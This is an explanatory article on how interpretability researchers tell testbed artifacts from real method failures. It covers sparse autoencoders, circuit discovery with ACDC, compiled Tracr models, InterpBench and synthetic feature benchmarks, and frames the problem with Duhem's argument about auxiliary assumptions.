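# Testbed artifacts and genuine method failures in interpretability evaluation

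## What a failed test on a model with a known answer shows

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Its methods produce claims about the network's internals, such as that one direction in its activity represents a concept, or that a small set of its components carries out a task. These claims are hard to check on a large language model because nobody knows the true answer. Researchers therefore also run their methods on ground-truth testbeds, which are models or datasets whose features or mechanism the experimenter knows by construction.

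When a method fails a test on a testbed, the method may not work. It is also possible that the testbed is unlike the networks the method was designed for, the answer key is wrong, the experimenter ran the method badly, or the score measures something other than success.

### What the methods claim

When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activation vector. Features are the properties of the input that this vector encodes, such as whether a text is in French. Much interpretability work relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and a vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

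A layer with 768 numbers has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a network may need many more features than that. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. This number is positive when only feature 1 is on, negative when only feature 2 is on, and zero when neither is. The scheme fails when both are on, because $h$ is then also zero. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, this happens on a fraction $p^2$ of inputs, which is very small for rare features.

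Three features can fit into two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart, and a simple nonlinear readout recovers whichever one is active. If all three are equally active, they cancel and the vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features. Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. Researchers train this small network to rebuild activations from a few active units, or latents, out of a large dictionary. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, an activation vector $a$ yields latents $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat a$:

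$$f = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$ terms are weight matrices, the $b$ terms are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the matching latent sets how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using too many latents,

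$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \mathcal{S},$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is typically the sum of the latents' absolute values (the L1 norm) and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some designs drop the penalty. A TopK SAE, for instance, simply keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input. The average number of features, or of SAE latents, active on one input is the L0.

This loss has no term that depends on the network's real features. The idea that sparse reconstruction will align the decoder columns with those features is a hypothesis, and tests on known features examine it.

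Circuit discovery makes a different sort of claim, about which parts of a network carry out a particular behaviour. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process it at each position. These components form the nodes of a graph, with an edge wherever one component reads what another has written. A circuit is a subgraph that carries out the behaviour. Most discovery methods rest on activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the network. The first uses the original prompt and stores every internal value, and the second uses a corrupted prompt that lacks the information the task needs. In the third, the experimenter swaps one component's value from one run into the other and measures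 how much the output changes. ACDC, a widely used automated method, repeats this across the graph and removes the edges with the smallest effect. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit. Researchers usually judge it by its faithfulness, meaning whether the network still performs the task when they disable everything outside the circuit.

### Where the known answers come from

For a language model trained on ordinary text, neither claim can be checked against a known answer. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives this as the reason the field relies on indirect measures of SAE quality. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Testbeds provide a known answer in one of three ways.

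In a compiled model, such as those in *Tracr* (Lindner and colleagues, 2023), the transformer's weights come from a compiler that translates a known program, with no training. A toy model is trained, but on a task small or tightly controlled enough that the experimenter can establish the mechanism independently. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) imposes the mechanism during training. Its procedure rewards a network when swapping values inside it has the same effect as the corresponding swap in a known program, and penalizes it when components outside the intended circuit influence the output. The paper released 86 transformers trained this way.

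To make synthetic activations without a network, the experimenter draws a set of feature directions, decides at random which features fire on each sample and how strongly, and adds up the scaled directions. The SAE receives only the sums. Conjecture, an AI safety company, published an early test of this kind in 2022, with twice as many features as dimensions. The standard configuration of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark is far larger, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features fire on each sample. Some fire only when a "parent" feature does, and a few fire far more often than the rest.

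### Three scores for one SAE

The commonest score does not use the answer key at all. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that an SAE's reconstruction captures:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \hat x\|_2^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2\right]}$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. A value of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average activation.

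Feature recovery is how closely the learned directions match the true ones, and researchers usually measure it by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. One version looks up, for each true feature $f_i$, the nearest latent in the dictionary:

$$\text{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

with $d_j$ the decoder column of latent $j$. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use this version and count a feature as found if its nearest latent has a similarity above 0.8. Two features may share a nearest latent.

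The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) forbids such sharing. It pairs latents with true features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity (the Hungarian algorithm finds it), and averages over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{matching}} |\cos(f_i, d_j)|$$

where $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ the number of true features.

An example with three features shows how much these scores can differ. Let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. On half of the inputs, features 1 and 2 fire together at strength 1, and on the other half, feature 3 fires alone. Suppose training produces an SAE with three latents. Latent A points halfway between $f_1$ and $f_2$, latent B points along $f_3$, and latent C is a copy of B that never fires. A and B together reconstruct every input exactly, so explained variance is 1.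 The nearest-latent similarities are 0.71, 0.71 and 1, which average 0.80, and only feature 3 clears the 0.8 threshold. One-to-one matching can pair A with feature 1 or feature 2 but not both, so the other feature pairs with C at similarity 0. The MCC is (0.71 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.57.

If SAE A stays the same but the data changes so that exactly one feature fires on each input, each equally often, A reconstructs features 1 and 2 badly and explained variance drops to 0.5. The nearest-latent scores and the MCC do not change, because they depend only on directions.

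This SAE's MCC is not clear evidence that it failed. Features 1 and 2 always fire together in the original data, so no method that sees only those activations could discover that there are two of them.

### What a failure refutes

This is an old problem in the philosophy of science. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, an extract from his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, Duhem argued that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation. The physicist needs other theories, including theories about the instruments, to derive a prediction from the hypothesis and to establish whether the prediction came true. A failed prediction shows that there is at least one error among the hypothesis and these other theories, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

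One of Duhem's examples bears closely on interpretability. The physicist F. E. Neumann held that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, two particular beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. He ran the experiment, saw no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by measuring brightness by average potential energy instead, much as one might challenge the metric used in a modern benchmark.

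Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a whole living patient from the symptoms, where a watchmaker can take the watch apart and inspect each wheel. He confined the claim to physics. W. V. O. Quine later extended it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, to all knowledge: beliefs face experience together, as a web, and one can hold on to any one of them by making large enough changes elsewhere. For the testing of interpretability methods Duhem's narrower point is enough. The hypothesis under test is that the method works ($M$), and it predicts a good score only in company with four auxiliary assumptions, things besides the method's soundness that must hold for the test to predict success. The testbed lies in the intended regime ($R$), the answer key is right ($K$), the experimenter set the method up properly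 ($S$), and the metric measures the property claimed ($Q$). So

$$M \wedge R \wedge K \wedge S \wedge Q \Rightarrow \text{success},$$

and a failure establishes only that at least one of the five is false.

The intended regime is the set of conditions under which a method's developers claim that it works, such as sparse, linearly represented features. An SAE that cannot handle the 120-degree triangle with all three features constantly active does not contradict those claims, because the features are not sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead test SAEs on synthetic data in which the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction. SAEs are designed for this situation, so one that fails there has little hope on a real model. They call this a lower-bound test. The argument holds if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in any other respect. They estimate that the overlap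 between directions in their benchmark is about what a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. If real networks of that size represent fewer features, the benchmark is harder than reality in that respect.

An answer key can be wrong, or it can list only one of several right answers. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on a copying task (after "A B C D … A B C", the model must produce D) in five language models, varying only how common the tokens were. They extracted 75 circuits, and the circuits for rare and common tokens differed in structure. Yet edges found for one band of token frequency generally helped on the others, and in every model but the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on a single band also gave different circuits. They conclude that ACDC samples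 from a class of equally valid subgraphs. If an answer key held only one of these subgraphs, the others would be scored as errors.

Proper set-up includes every choice the experimenter makes. In Conjecture's experiments, the SAE recovered the true features when the sparsity weight was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, and larger dictionaries needed larger weights. Testing only one badly chosen weight would have produced a clear negative result for a method that worked on those data. In circuit discovery, choices such as how to corrupt the prompt can change the resulting circuit.

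The three-feature SAE already illustrated the assumption about the metric, since the same latents on the same data score 1, 0.80 or 0.57 depending on the formula. Circuit scores similarly depend on which edges the evaluation keeps. Some evaluations keep only the edges that the method selected, while others keep every outgoing edge of any component where a selected edge starts. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the looser rule raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

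How much a failed test should count against the method depends on how confident one was beforehand in the other four assumptions. Duhem likewise wrote that the physicist's conclusion is only as valid as his confidence in the rest of the group. Suppose a researcher gives the method a 50% chance of working, gives each auxiliary assumption an independent 90% chance of holding, and assumes the test fails whenever any of the five is false. All four auxiliaries then hold with probability 0.66, and a failed test lowers the method's chance from 50% to about 26%. With 99% confidence in each auxiliary, the same failure lowers it to about 4%.

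A method failure is a wrong answer that the method gives even though the testbed, answer key, set-up and metric are all sound. A testbed artifact is a bad result caused by the testbed, answer key, set-up or metric rather than by the method. The method and the test can both be flawed, because more than one of the five statements can be false at once. Finding a defect in the test therefore weakens or removes this result as evidence against the method, but does not show that the method works.

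Blaming an auxiliary assumption for a failed test is sometimes justified. When Newton's mechanics predicted the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When the theory also predicted the wrong orbit for Mercury, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the two cases to show that a failed prediction does not determine which assumption to give up. Interpretability researchers need rules for telling whether a failure comes from the testbed or the method, and the most useful ones require evidence of a testbed defect beyond the failure itself.

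### Controls, and passes that come too easily

Unlike Duhem's doctor, who cannot dissect the patient, an interpretability researcher can often examine the parts of a test separately, usually with controls. A positive control is a case known to be right, which a sound test must accept, and a negative control is a case known to be wrong or empty, which a sound test must reject.

Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks uses both positive and negative controls. For the positive control, he wrote an SAE by hand whose decoder columns are the first 4,096 true directions of the synthetic data and whose latents take exactly the true values. Its MCC is 1 by construction, so a benchmark that ranks it low is flawed. For negative controls, he randomised a trained SAE's weights or shuffled its decoder directions, and he also set tasks about features outside the range the SAE had room to learn. The hand-written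 SAE can show that a metric is able to detect success, but not that any training run could produce such an SAE.

A failed test is stronger evidence of a problem with the method, rather than the testbed, when another method succeeds under the same conditions. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, gave every feature the same firing rate, and trained four kinds of SAE with the dictionary size and L0 set to the true values. Three of them explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, which selects the strongest latents across a batch of inputs instead of input by input, found 3 of the 3,200. The TopK SAE found 99.9%. All four were tested on the same activations and scored against the same true features with the same metric, so the failures can't be explained by data that makes recovery impossible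 or a metric that no method can satisfy. The comparison doesn't show whether the three SAEs failed because of their designs or how they were trained. In a variant where some features fired far more often than others, TopK found only 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, so there was no near-complete success to rule out a problem with the testbed.

Positive controls matter just as much for null results. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that rare and common tokens are processed by different computations, but their tests might have been unable to detect such a difference. So they trained small transformers on a task where the model had to copy from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from memory after another. In six trained models, knocking out components confirmed directly that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. The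 same pipeline detected the difference when applied to those models.

Controls also guard against the opposite error, in which a method passes because the testbed made the test too easy. Korznikov and colleagues suspect this of earlier synthetic work on SAEs. Those studies, including Conjecture's, typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs on real models commonly have 32 or more latents per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues therefore used a ratio of 32, and the encouraging results from 2022 mostly disappeared. Their experiments also differ from Conjecture's in SAE design and firing pattern, so the ratio may not be the whole explanation.

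According to a summary by Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that predicts chess moves and scored the SAEs by how well their latents reconstruct the board. At the model's first layer, where other measurements showed little information about the board, the score was 0.52. Many pieces stay on their starting squares, so much of the board is predictable without looking at the game. When the researchers masked the pieces that had not moved, the score fell to 0.01.

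## Compiled models, which have no superposition

An experimenter can be very confident about which mechanism a compiled model uses, because the model wasn't trained and so training couldn't have produced a different one. But compiled networks look little like trained ones, and whether that spoils a test depends on the method being tested.

### From program to weights

*Tracr* compiles programs written in RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe computations a transformer can carry out. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the text. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, roughly as an MLP block does. A select-aggregate operation acts like an attention head. Its "select" step determines which positions each position attends to, and its "aggregate" step averages a variable over those positions.

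The main example is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler first draws the program as a graph with one node per operation. It works out every value each variable can take, which it can do because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and maximum length in advance. It then translates each node separately into a block of weights. The comparison with "x" becomes an MLP that acts as a lookup table, and the other two lines become one attention head. A head gives every position a query and a key, scores how well each query matches each key, and averages information from the positions with high scores. Here both queries and keys encode positions, and the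 weights produce a high score wherever the key's position is no later than the query's. The compiler multiplies all scores by 100, so the head gives almost equal weight to the selected positions and almost none to the rest.

Next, the compiler assigns the blocks to layers. The architecture alternates attention and MLP blocks, starting with attention, but this program needs its MLP first, so the finished model has four blocks and the first and last do nothing. Finally, the compiler lays out the residual stream (the running vector that every block reads from and adds to) and writes the weight matrices to match.

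In this layout, every variable gets its own dimensions, perpendicular to all the others, and no other variable may use them anywhere in the network. A categorical variable, such as the letter, takes one dimension per possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 elsewhere. A number takes a single dimension. The fraction model has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input (letter, position and some constants), one for `is_x` and one for the running fraction. This separation lets the compiler translate each node on its own, since a block can safely read its inputs only if no unrelated block writes to the same dimensions. The compiler makes the vector as long as the layout requires, so the number of dimensions grows with the number of features and there is no superposition.

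Compiled models also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero, as Gupta and colleagues point out. They found a KL divergence of 6.87 between the weight distributions of the compiled fraction model and a network trained in the ordinary way on the same task, where identical distributions would give 0. Compiled models also lack layer normalisation, which in most language models rescales the activation vector before it enters a block. The fraction model stores 1/3 as a length along one direction, and rescaling would change that number depending on what else the vector contained. Each variable in a compiled model lies along the vector's own coordinates, so a researcher can read it by printing the activations.

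### An SAE with nothing to disentangle

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on the fraction model's activations just after the input enters the residual stream, ignoring the marker that opens each sequence. With four letters (a, b, c and x) and four positions, every activation is the sum of a constant vector, one of four letter directions and one of four position directions. The SAE's offset can absorb the constant, leaving eight perpendicular directions of length 1, two of which appear in each activation.

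An SAE with eight latents, one along each direction, reconstructs every activation exactly, with two latents active at strength 1. But researchers usually give an SAE many more latents than the layer has dimensions, because they expect superposition. With sixteen latents there is another perfect solution, which has one latent for each combination of letter and position, such as "x in position 3":

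$$f_{t,p} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sqrt{2}\,(a_t + a_p - 1)\right), \qquad d_{t,p} = \frac{e_t + e_p}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $e_t$ and $e_p$ are the directions for letter $t$ and position $p$, $a_t$ and $a_p$ are the activation's coordinates along them, and $d_{t,p}$ is the latent's decoder column. When both the letter and the position are present, the latent is $\sqrt{2}$ and contributes exactly $e_t + e_p$ to the reconstruction. When only one is present, the latent is zero.

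The L1 penalty for this solution is about 1.41 per input, against 2 for the solution that matches the program's variables, so training with that penalty favours the combinations. Every true direction then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its nearest latent. Explained variance is 1, but the MCC is 0.71, and by the 0.8 threshold that Korznikov and colleagues use, the SAE has found none of the eight directions. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ has no penalty, and both solutions reconstruct perfectly, so its loss does not favour either. If it learns the one that matches the variables, the other eight latents have nothing to represent. Any dictionary with more latents than the network has variables must either leave the extra latents unused or use them to split up what fewer latents could cover.

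The opposite problem appears later in the network. After the MLP runs, the direction for the letter x and the direction for `is_x` are always active together, so a sparse dictionary does better by merging them, as in the three-feature example.

These failures are weak evidence against SAEs, because SAEs are meant to undo superposition and this network has none. The preference for combinations comes from the sparsity penalty and from letter and position varying independently, both of which can also occur in networks with superposition. The failures are therefore a reason to look for combination latents in those networks, but measuring how much these latents matter would require testing those networks directly.

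A pass would show even less. The coordinate axes of the residual stream already match the variables, so an untrained dictionary made of those axes has an MCC of 1, and the test cannot distinguish a working SAE from no method. The compiler's developers suggest that rotating the axes would hide the variables from simple inspection, but the variables would still be perpendicular, and an SAE would have no interference to remove. They advise researchers to treat tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", and warn that some methods might depend on properties that real networks have and compiled ones lack. SAEs are a clear example because they are designed for networks with superposition.

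### Adding superposition by compression

The same developers tried to make their models more realistic by forcing superposition on them. They squeezed the residual stream from $D$ dimensions into a smaller number $d$ with a matrix $W$. Every block writes to the smaller space through $W$ and reads from it through the transpose of $W$. They froze all the other weights and trained only $W$ to minimise

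$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \sum_{i} \left(h_i(x) - \hat{h}_{W,i}(x)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is the error in the final output, and $h_i$ and $\hat{h}_{W,i}$ are the outputs of layer $i$ in the original and compressed models.

The fraction model solved its task about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14, but did worse with fewer than 6. In a version with 8 dimensions, the variables the program needs (the letter x, `is_x` and the running fraction) mostly kept their own dimensions. The position values, which never occur together, shared space along directions that were not perpendicular, as earlier work on superposition would predict for sparse features. `is_x` also shared some space with the letter x, which carries the same information. The compressed model dropped the letters a, b and c because the program doesn't need to distinguish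 them.

Compression brings the model closer to the kind SAEs are meant for, but it also makes the original program an inaccurate answer key. An SAE that found no latent for the letter b in the compressed model would be right, but scoring it against the original program would count b as missing.

Compression changed a second program more deeply. The program sorts a list of distinct numbers by computing each number's target position and then moving the number there. The compressed model had almost perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. The developers traced the gap to the target position. The compiled model gives each possible position its own dimension, whereas the compressed model appeared to store the position as a single number. A method that reported this numerical code would be marked wrong against the program's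 labels even though it described the network correctly. The developers call this a setback for building compression into the compiler, because its labels would no longer be an exact ground truth, but they also see the discrepancies as a way to learn how networks naturally represent things. Gupta and colleagues add that compression leaves the model's structure unchanged, including the components that are entirely zero.

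### The same models as a test of circuit discovery

Circuit discovery does not assume superposition. ACDC overwrites the whole signal on an edge at once, so the arrangement of variables inside that signal does not affect the procedure. The compiled fraction model has components that matter, components that do nothing, and known connections between them, which are exactly what a test of circuit discovery needs. The same network can therefore be within ACDC's intended regime and outside an SAE's. Because the regime depends on what each method claims to do, a researcher has to justify a testbed separately for each method.

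Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) and tested it on two compiled models, the fraction program and one that reverses a sequence. They compared it with two methods they had adapted from earlier work. Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off. Head importance scoring (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. All three methods replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt.

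Each method can return circuits of different sizes, depending on how strict the experimenter makes it. A ROC curve plots the share of true edges a method finds against the share of wrong edges it includes, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises it. An AUC of 1 means that the method ranks every true edge above every wrong one. The edge-level results were poor:

| Method | AUC, fraction program | AUC, reversal program |
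|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 0.200 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.577 |
| SP | 0.525 | 0.193 |

Conmy and colleagues say in their main text that ACDC has the best AUC on the reversal program, but HISP is well ahead in their table. The AUCs near 0.2 don't necessarily mean that the methods did worse than guessing. The researchers joined the points on each curve in the most pessimistic way, so a method that returns only a few different circuits can score below 0.5 for that reason alone. When they replaced activations with zeros instead, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero.

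Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explained the difference by looking at the fraction program. The head that computes the average reads `is_x` from the MLP and also reads directly from the input, where it uses only the position of each letter. The positions are the same in the original and corrupted prompts, so replacing the original position signal with the corrupted one changes nothing, and ACDC removes the edge.

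Replacing the signal with zeros removes the position information. In the compiled model described above, this makes all the head's scores equal, so the head averages over the whole sequence, including the opening marker. For "x a c x", the output becomes 2/5 at every position. Under this kind of ablation (deleting or overwriting a signal), the edge is necessary.

Conmy and colleagues' answer key was the circuit needed when activations are replaced with zeros, but the methods in their main test replaced them with corrupted activations. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the circuit needed with corrupted activations, all three recovered it perfectly on both programs. Miller and colleagues had also changed SP and HISP to score edges directly. Conmy and colleagues' versions scored components and then included every edge between two important ones, which can also cause errors.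 ACDC already worked on edges, so the mismatched answer key probably caused its low scores.

Those scores were a testbed artifact, and the evidence for this is independent of the failure, because anyone can read in the program which information the disputed edge carries. Whether the old or the new key is correct depends on how the task is defined. The circuit should include the edge if working out the position is part of the task, but not if the task takes the position for granted. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define the best circuit, because the choice of ablation partly determines the task.

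This also affects circuits in trained networks, where there is no known program to check against. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then re-evaluated a well-known GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score is the percentage of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit, reported 87%. They had specified the circuit as edges at particular positions in the sentence, but tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at those positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median score was well above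 100%. Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

The choice of ablation can change what a bad score means, as with a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. With average activations outside the circuit, a model that has lost all the relevant information gets about 33% right, which is chance. With activations from a corrupted prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it gets 0%, because the replacements push it towards the wrong sport.

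### Training a network to follow a known program

Compiled models are better for testing circuit discovery than for testing SAEs, but their unnatural weights may still be a problem. In a compiled model, an unused component contributes exactly nothing, so any threshold separates it from the used ones. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tune circuit methods on networks this unrealistic. Their InterpBench networks keep the known circuit but get their weights from training.

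Gupta and colleagues start from a compiled model and match each of its components to one in a new transformer with up to four attention heads per layer. They train the new transformer to respond to swaps as the known program does, using an earlier technique called interchange intervention training. That technique never swaps anything in the unmatched components, so they can perform part of the computation, and in practice they did. The researchers added a penalty on unmatched components to prevent this.

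Of the 86 networks, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench, an existing collection. The published evaluation covers the IOI network and 16 of the program networks. In those 16, no unmatched component changed more than 9% of outputs when the researchers swapped its value, and most changed none. When training the networks they added later, the researchers swapped the values of several unmatched components at once, so that one could not take over when another was disabled.

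The new networks' weights were much closer to those of ordinarily trained networks. On the fraction task, their KL divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on all three kinds of network and measured each one's accuracy after ablating the parts ACDC had rejected. Across ACDC thresholds, the new networks' accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 with that of ordinarily trained networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. However, the ordinarily trained networks were tiny and trained on the same single task, so they are still far from language models. With only one task, the networks also have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their evaluation.

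Which components count as part of the true circuit again depends on the ablation method. Gupta and colleagues trained these networks by swapping activations between inputs. When they replaced activations with averages instead, the unmatched components still had almost no effect. But when they used zeros in a network that tracks opening and closing tokens, half of the unmatched components changed at least 75% of outputs. They acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

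A harder test is to ablate all the unmatched components at once. When their activations were replaced with averages, the network for the fraction program had 0% accuracy, counting an answer as correct if it was within 0.05 of the original. At a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy was 84%, but that is a loose standard for a fraction between 0 and 1. Several of the classification networks kept more than 90% of their accuracy. The researchers attribute the losses to ablating many components together, which produces activations unlike any the network normally has. That may be right, but under this test the labelled circuits in some of these networks still do not reproduce the behaviour on their own.

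ACDC and SP performed about equally in Conmy and colleagues' comparison, which used the two compiled models and several circuits found by hand in trained networks. On the 16 networks in this benchmark, ACDC did clearly better than the original SP, which scores components. Gupta and colleagues also tested edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every swap at once, and a version of SP that scores edges. The last column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score of the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

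| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| SP on components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| SP on edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

Gupta and colleagues' figures support their claim that ACDC is substantially better than SP on components, but not their claim that it is substantially better than SP on edges. The advantage over SP on edges is below 0.56, their threshold for a small effect. Much of the gap between ACDC and the original SP may therefore come from scoring components rather than edges. EAP with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several points, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

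The testbed may also have influenced the ranking. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because they had trained each one until it passed every swap test perfectly. SP and EAP rely on gradients, while ACDC does not. EAP also has weaknesses that other researchers had already identified, and these may partly explain its poor result. But Gupta and colleagues present the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, in which a method that fails on these small networks will also fail on large language models. That inference is unreliable for a method that failed because of gradients peculiar to how these networks were trained.

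## Synthetic features: sparsity, independence and whether recovery is possible

Compiled models have no superposition, so they can't test a method meant to undo it. Synthetic activations do have superposition, and the experimenter chooses how many features share how many dimensions, how often each feature fires, and whether features fire independently. Any of these choices can make recovering the features easier or harder than it is in a language model, and an extreme choice can make it impossible.

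### The test and its revised claim

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 feature directions uniformly at random in 100 dimensions. Each feature fired independently of the others on each sample. The strengths of active features came from a log-normal distribution and were always positive and mostly close to 1. The activation was the sum of the active directions, each scaled by its strength. In the constant setting, each feature fired on 0.625% of samples. In the long-tailed setting, firing rates ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Both settings averaged about 20 active features per sample.

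They trained four SAE designs on these data: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside the full one and trains each to reconstruct the input on its own. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. The table uses the 0.8 similarity threshold.

| SAE design | Features found, constant setting | Features found, long-tailed setting |
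|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

Korznikov and colleagues first reported, in their February 2026 abstract, that SAEs recover only 9% of the true features. They later limited the claim to three of the four designs, which recover 7–9%. The fourth design's result helps to explain how the other three fail.

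In the constant setting, TopK succeeded almost completely on the same samples, so the other three methods' failures can't be explained by unrecoverable data, an unattainable threshold or a wrong dictionary size. TopK's success also shows that having 32 features per dimension did not by itself prevent recovery.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active latents, which leaves fewer other representations for training to settle on. That limit matches the data poorly, because the number of active features varies between samples and is exactly 20 in only about 9% of them. BatchTopK can use more latents on samples with more active features and fewer on the rest, so it should be able to express a solution about as good as TopK's. If it can, its training failed to find that solution.

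A researcher could check this by starting a BatchTopK SAE at the true directions and continuing to train it. If the SAE stayed there, the original failure came from optimization, and if it drifted away, the training objective is lower at a wrong answer. The second outcome is plausible because, according to *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, several known SAE failures, such as merging two features into one latent, can lower the sparse-reconstruction objective even with unlimited data. Better optimization would not remove those failures.

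In the long-tailed setting, the rarest features may simply have fired too seldom for any of the four designs to learn them.

### How a few features can explain most of the variance

In the long-tailed setting, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Part of the reason is that a small number of features did most of the firing. The following estimate is an original calculation from the published settings, not a result in the paper. When firing rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$, the features with rates above $p_c$ supply this share of all firings:

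$$\frac{p_{\max} - p_c}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

The highest firing probability is $p_{\max} = 10^{-1.2} \approx 0.063$, and the lowest, $p_{\min} = 10^{-5.5}$, is negligible. The scale covers 4.3 powers of ten, so the most frequent tenth of the features starts at $p_c = 10^{-1.63} \approx 0.023$. This tenth accounts for $(0.063 - 0.023)/0.063$, or about 63%, of all activations. Activation strengths follow the same distribution for every feature, so it also contributes about 63% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues found that the SAEs captured almost exclusively the most frequent features, which is enough for a respectable reconstruction.

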